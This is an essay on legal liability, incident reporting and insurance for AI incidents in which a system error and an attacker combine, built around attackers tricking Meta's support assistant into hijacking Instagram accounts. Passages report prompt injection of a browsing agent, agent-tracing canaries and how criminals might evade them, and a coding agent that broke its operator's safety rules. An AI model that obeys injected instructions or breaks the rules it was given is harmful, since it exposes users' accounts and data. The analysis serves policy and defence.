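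**Limits on use in court.** American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from lawsuits for damages, though claimants can use its staff's factual findings. A 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure goes further by barring courts from admitting the reports that companies must send to the government, or documents that exist only to prepare them.

Victims may object that this hides the best evidence from the people who need it most. The objection is strong if the protection extends to the underlying facts, because a company could shield an embarrassing log by including it in its report. It is much weaker if the law protects only the report, because a victim of the hijackings would lose Meta's written explanation but could still ask a court for the assistant's logs, the history of the email check and the results of any tests.

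**Leniency for people who report.** NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for American aviation since 1976. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, but the scheme does not protect deliberate violations or crimes. A version for AI could protect an engineer who reports that a test was skipped, without protecting an attacker. It should not excuse companies from compensating victims, just as the aviation scheme does not excuse airlines from compensating injured passengers. A company that could cancel its liability by reporting an incident would have less reason to prevent it.

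### What a report on a compound incident needs

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework in February 2025 so that governments could collect comparable reports. Only seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* says the EU aims to align its own system with the framework.

A short list of mandatory details makes it easier for countries and companies to take part. But a company can leave out the optional details, and it has the most reason to do so when they concern its own mistakes.

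The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. It therefore includes both a voice-cloning scam in which the tool worked perfectly and a harmful system failure with no attacker. To identify a compound incident, officials also need to know whether misuse and malfunction occurred together and whether the harm required both.

| Information needed | Instagram hijackings |
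|---|---|
| The system's error and the evidence for it | It sent reset links to unfamiliar addresses; Meta's letter blames a bug |
| The deliberate act | Attackers requested links for accounts that were not theirs |
| Whether the harm required the error, the attack or both | Both |
| The permissions involved and who granted them | Power to start a password reset, granted by Meta |
| Safeguards that failed or were missing | Email check failed; location check was easy to fool; two-factor authentication was optional |
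| When the error began, when attackers first used it and when the company found out | Unknown; 17 April 2026 or earlier; 31 May 2026 |
| Whether other products share the weakness | Meta said it was reviewing similar recovery processes |

Separate entries for the error and the attack would let a company report before it knows which mattered more. They would also make missing information easier to notice. For example, Meta's letter says when Meta discovered the vulnerability but not when the bug entered the code. An investigator would need both dates to judge how many chances the company had to find the bug.

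The company should also state in the report how it knows each answer. In the Instagram case, the entry for the error relies on what Meta itself said, whereas outsiders could see the attackers' method on video. An authority receiving the report could then decide which claims to check against the logs.

### When everyone knows which company was involved

More complete reports would identify responsible companies more often, but that may not be enough to make them answer for the harm. Richards and colleagues examined the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025 and 4,743 related reports. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response from a developer or deployer. Only 48 incidents had any tagged reports, and 97% of those reports did not meet the database's definition of an official response. Many recorded what victims, parents or politicians had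 done. Others quoted a company's reply to a journalist, which often blamed a supplier or a customer.

In almost 45% of all incidents, a single known organisation had both developed and deployed the system, so it should have been easy to hold responsible. But these cases made up only 33% of the incidents with responses. Cases in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with responses. By these figures, about 4% of the incidents with a single known organisation had a tagged response, compared with about 15% of those where neither was known.

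Those percentages overstate how well the second group fared. When nobody knew who had made a deepfake, the responses came from people demanding action, not from the person responsible. After fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and legislators took up the issue. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that being identifiable does not by itself make a company explain what happened. The sample is also small and depends on what English-language media covered and what a few busy volunteers submitted.

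Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that the response to an incident depends on who was harmed. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay produced racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post and promised to improve. When another Microsoft system harmed an organisation, the company opened an official investigation within a month. Ordinary users seem to have less power to demand an answer, unless the law gives it to them. In seven of the incidents with responses, a system that one company both developed and deployed had harmed users. Authorities held the company to account in three of these, sometimes under existing trading or data law.

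The Instagram hijackings fit this pattern. It was public knowledge that Meta had built and deployed the assistant, and account holders had complained for years that the company didn't reply to them. Meta's most detailed public explanation is in letters to state attorneys general about exposed data.

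## Who should bear the cost when the attacker cannot be made to pay

Attackers seldom repay the people who lost money or accounts. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a federal judge, proposed deciding who should pay by starting from costs rather than blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should keep the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them as low as possible, which often means putting the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

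For compound incidents, the argument runs as follows:

1. Victims often can't identify the attacker, and many attackers whom the police do identify have no money.
2. People who don't expect to pay damages have little reason to fear them.
3. Liability that falls only on attackers therefore prevents few attacks and compensates few victims.
4. Some other party could often have prevented the harm for less than the harm cost, and would have done so if it had expected to pay.
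5. The law should therefore put the cost on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply.

Damages do little to deter an attacker who will probably never have to pay them. Suppose a hijacker makes $1,000 from an account, causes $5,000 of harm and has a 2% chance of having to pay for it. The expected damages are 0.02 × $5,000, or $100, so the hijacking is still profitable. Damages would have to exceed $50,000 to change that, and few hijackers have $50,000. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent, but it also depends on somebody finding the hijacker.

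The fifth step also assumes that the purpose of liability is to reduce costs. Someone who thinks its purpose is to make wrongdoers repair their wrongs could accept the first four steps and reject this one. The disagreement matters less in compound incidents than elsewhere, because the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply has often also done something wrong.

### Finding the person behind an agent

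Attackers are harder to find when they act through AI agents, which strengthens the argument. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim and the company hosting the agent's model each hold half the evidence. The victim sees what the agent did but not which model it used or whose account paid for it. The hosting company has logs linked to accounts but can't tell which session did the damage. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company was reconstructing the agents' actions while OpenAI separately investigated odd activity in its own tests. The source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

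Human attackers leave scattered evidence as well, and investigators can piece it together using platform records, payments and court orders. But each case needs its own inquiry across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

Chocron and colleagues propose a shortcut for identifying the account behind an agent. A police force or a platform's abuse team plants a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent is about to read, such as an invented reference code in a support message. It then asks the hosting company to search its logs from a narrow period for that code. A match identifies the session and the account. A criminal could filter out strange codes before they reach the model, so the researchers also designed canaries from features the agent needs to do its job well, such as the topic and tone of a telephone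 call. In their tests, the codes worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and the second kind withstood attempts at evasion.

The method doesn't cover models that criminals run on their own machines. Chocron and colleagues reply that even capable attackers use hosted models, and cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets. The authority also has to reach the agent while it is active, and the account may be under a false name.

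A more basic problem in compound incidents is that the search finds the agent's owner, who may not be the attacker. If hidden instructions on a web page make a company's browsing agent steal data, the search identifies the company but not whoever wrote the instructions. The method would have added nothing in the Instagram case, where attackers typed their requests directly into Meta's own assistant. Better tracing would help most against criminals who run their own agents. In many other cases it would identify a careless company that can afford to pay, which makes it more urgent to decide who should bear the cost.

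### Comparing precautions

To find the cheapest preventer, one has to compare the price of each precaution with the harm it prevents, and add up the price for everyone who must take it. Suppose hijackings through a support assistant cost a company's 10 million account holders $2 million a year in total. With invented but plausible figures, three precautions might compare like this:

| Precaution | Who takes it | Cost | Loss prevented | Net result |
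|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and repair the email check | Deployer | $50,000 | $1.8 million | Gain of $1.75 million |
| Train the model to be warier of recovery requests | Developer | $1 million | $600,000 | Loss of $400,000 |
| Turn on two-factor authentication | Users | $5 million | $1.9 million | Loss of $3.1 million |

The users' figure assumes that each person spends two minutes, worth 50 cents, which adds up to $5 million for 10 million people. A full comparison would also count benefits elsewhere, since two-factor authentication stops other attacks too. If 100 similar companies used the same model, the developer's $1 million would be worth spending because it would prevent $60 million in losses.

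A developer is most likely to be the party that can prevent harm most cheaply when many products share the same error. For example, invented package names are easy to measure, and a developer that reduces them protects all its customers at once. When an agent installs packages by itself, the tool maker can probably prevent the harm more cheaply by making the agent search before it installs. The tool maker also counts as a developer because it built the system, even if another company trained the model.

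Brinsa points out that deployers supply an agent's credentials, choose which systems it can reach and set its transaction limits. PocketOS's coding agent broke the explicit safety rules the company had given it, but it never exceeded its access. Limiting access often takes little effort, and the model's developer can't do it because it doesn't know what each customer's systems contain. An owner who lets strangers send messages to an agent with administrator rights, as in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, could remove the danger in a few minutes.

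Sometimes, though less often, the user is the one who could most easily have prevented the harm. Suppose a coding tool warns a programmer that a package is two days old and has hardly any downloads, and the programmer installs it anyway. The tool maker could block all new packages, but some programmers need them, and only this programmer knows whether the risk is worthwhile. An engineer at Softjourn prevented an attack by making the same check.

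Courts won't always have reliable figures for such comparisons. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested the easier question of who was in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result. For a new AI assistant, that will usually be one of the companies behind it, since users can't inspect its code or permissions.

### Objections to making companies pay

A company that has to pay for attackers' crimes may withdraw a useful product. Suppose an assistant saves account holders $10 million worth of time a year, earns its company $1 million and leads to $2 million in losses from hijackings that no affordable precaution would stop. If the company must pay for those losses, it will shut the assistant down, leaving society as a whole $9 million a year worse off. The law can avoid this by making companies pay only for harm that a worthwhile precaution would have prevented, as negligence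 law tries to do, but then victims of the remaining hijackings get nothing.

Users might also become careless if companies always compensated them. This worry seems exaggerated for account theft, since money doesn't restore the privacy of messages that a stranger has read. Where it is justified, comparative fault already lets courts reduce the damages awarded to a user who ignored an easy precaution.

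A small developer may be as unable to pay as the attacker. Heavy liability could even push customers from large companies to small ones that can't pay. Requiring insurance is one solution, though it makes starting a company more expensive. Developers that publish a model's weights can't repair copies on other people's computers or see how anyone uses them, but they can still test the model before release and document its weaknesses. After release, the company that puts the model into a product is usually better placed to prevent harm. The EU's Product Liability Directive similarly exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

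In a compound incident, the company pays because of its own failure, and it may still sue the attacker. Compensation also isn't punishment, which the attacker alone would face in a criminal court. The most intuitive objection is that a firm shouldn't suffer for someone else's crime. The Federal Trade Commission accepted a version of this in December 2025, when it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that customers could use to produce fake reviews. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the commission rejected the idea that a generative AI tool is illegal merely because somebody might misuse it. Rytr's case differs from a compound incident, however, because its tool had made no error.

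The objection is stronger when the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply did nothing wrong. A bank might be able to stop a voice-cloning scam by delaying a suspicious payment, though it had no part in the deception. Since October 2024, Britain has nevertheless required banks to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. Customers who are grossly negligent can lose this protection. The rule shows that a legislature or regulator can make a company pay for a crime without treating the company as a wrongdoer. Such a rule is easier to defend for banks, which can spread the cost over millions of customers, than for a small software firm.

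### What 272 experts think

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. Participants rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 5, considering whether it ought to act, whether it could, and how far it contributed to the harm.

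For nearly all the risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies were rated about as high. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received ratings of 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One participant wrote that blaming affected people "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

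Among the experts who disagreed, one thought users should bear more responsibility than developers. If the law held knife makers responsible for stabbings, this expert argued, they would make only blunt knives. The comment was about discrimination by AI, but the argument applies more widely. It is persuasive when someone misuses a product that works properly. But a support assistant that gives other people's accounts to strangers is defective, like a knife whose blade flies off the handle, and fixing the defect doesn't make it less useful.

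The study's seven types of party include users but not attackers, so in the knife example, a person who stabs somebody and a person who slices bread belong to the same category. We therefore can't infer from the low ratings for users how the experts would divide responsibility between a company and a criminal.

There is also a good case for holding deployers responsible for security before model developers, because deployers control permissions. For example, a working email check at a single deployer would have prevented the Instagram hijackings. Saeri and colleagues argue that deployers would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms, which may be true of AI-designed weapons.

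The panel also probably did not represent the industry's views, since only nine participants reported working for a leading AI company. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel who should pay, and they describe disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which better data won't settle. The ratings are good evidence that specialists expect developers and governments to act first, but weaker evidence about liability, because a party can have a duty to reduce a risk without owing compensation every time the harm occurs.

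### Duties to prevent misuse in the EU

The EU AI Act requires some precautions in advance, regardless of who would later pay for the harm. Providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when they assess risks. Article 15 also requires them to make these systems resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses, including through "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which comes close to describing an error provoked by an attacker.

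Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties than providers. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the instructions don't identify dangerous permissions, these duties may not require a deployer to restrict them.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that malicious misuse of agents gets relatively little attention in the act. Most agents count as AI systems under the act, but many aren't high-risk, so the duties above don't apply to them. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the act relies too much on providers telling deployers what they need to know. This is harder with agents, because what an agent can do depends on tools and data the deployer adds later.

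The act requires more of companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. They must test these models against attack, reduce large-scale risks and protect the models from theft and tampering. The voluntary code of practice for these companies sets out extensive measures against misuse, but it is mainly about dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. A support assistant that gives away Instagram accounts would probably not be serious enough for it to cover.

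The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, but they could also affect who pays. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a product defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. A provider that ignored Article 15 of the AI Act could therefore find it much harder to blame the attacker's ingenuity. Meta's assistant almost certainly isn't high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to it, although data protection law already requires companies to secure personal data.

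### Lawsuits instead of rules in the United States

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

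This policy fits Calabresi's argument in one respect, because a company that expects to pay can choose the cheapest precautions itself. It works only if victims can win and have a reason to sue. If 20,000 people each lose $100, the total is $2 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $100. The victims would need a class action or a public authority to bring the case. Many might also be unable to recover their losses, because negligence and product liability law often exclude purely financial loss.

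American hacking law doesn't fill the gap. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the main federal statute covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Stanciuc cites Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warned that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. In a compound incident, the attacker did act intentionally, so the statute may apply to them, but they are unlikely to pay.

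At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that AI agents "have wills and desires of their own", according to WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026). He claimed that when companies said their agents had broken loose, the audit trails showed that the agents had followed instructions. He concluded that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

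Ferguson's remark, like California's AB 316, rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't settle who should pay when an outsider takes control of a company's AI. Read literally, it implies that the hijackers are responsible, since they gave the instructions that Meta's assistant followed. His opposition to the Rytr order suggests the same. But Brinsa infers that direction, knowledge, control and conduct matter most to Ferguson, and on that reading a company that gave its assistant dangerous powers would still bear some responsibility.

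The FTC's past cases support that reading. After hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times and stole the payment details of more than 619,000 customers, the agency sued Wyndham over its poor security. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the case proceed and rejected the argument that the hackers' crimes excused the company. Ferguson wants to rely on these existing powers and sees no need yet for new laws. The FTC has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026).

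Members of Congress have proposed changing liability law, and Stanciuc describes two of these proposals. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. It would cover attacks in which criminals use a capable model to break into other systems, but probably not those in which they trick a support assistant. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan goes further and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That would compensate more victims, but it would also increase the risk that companies withdraw useful products.

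A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Whether such a rule covers harm caused by an AI error and an attacker together depends on whose intention counts. Meta didn't intend its assistant to send reset links to strangers, but the hijackers did. If "unintended" means unintended by the developer, the rule covers actions that an attacker provoked. If it means unintended by anyone, the developer would not be liable for those actions, and victims would lose protection when they are least likely to recover money from anyone else.

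The first reading makes more sense, because a rule about developers' liability naturally concerns what developers intended. But a developer's lawyers would argue for the second. Legislators could prevent the dispute by writing the rule to cover actions the developer did not intend, "whether or not another person provoked them".

The meaning of "third parties" could also be disputed. Instagram's account holders have a contract with Meta, so a court might decide that they are not third parties. It might decide the same about a programmer who pays for a coding assistant. People whose data the malware later stole from the programmer's company would still be third parties.

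### What insurers cover

Insurance determines whether a company that owes damages can pay them. The attacker's own insurance is no help, because liability policies normally exclude harm that the policyholder causes on purpose.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader clause that excludes claims based on almost any use of AI from some professional and management policies. A small deployer with such an exclusion might go bankrupt after one large claim, leaving the victim unpaid.

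Some companies sell cover for AI-related losses that other policies leave out. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition extended its policies to security failures caused by AI and to payment fraud that uses deepfakes. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London against claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected.

A compound incident could fall between these two kinds of policy. A cyber insurer might refuse a claim because the assistant carried out a request and nobody broke into anything, while an insurer of AI errors might refuse it because the cause was a crime. A deployer can reduce this risk by asking both insurers, before it buys, whether they would pay if someone talked its assistant into giving away a customer's account. Insurers that cover such losses have a reason to ask for precautions, such as limited permissions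 and a test of the recovery process with a false email address. They could charge less to companies that take these precautions, which would give deployers a reason to act before any court has ruled.
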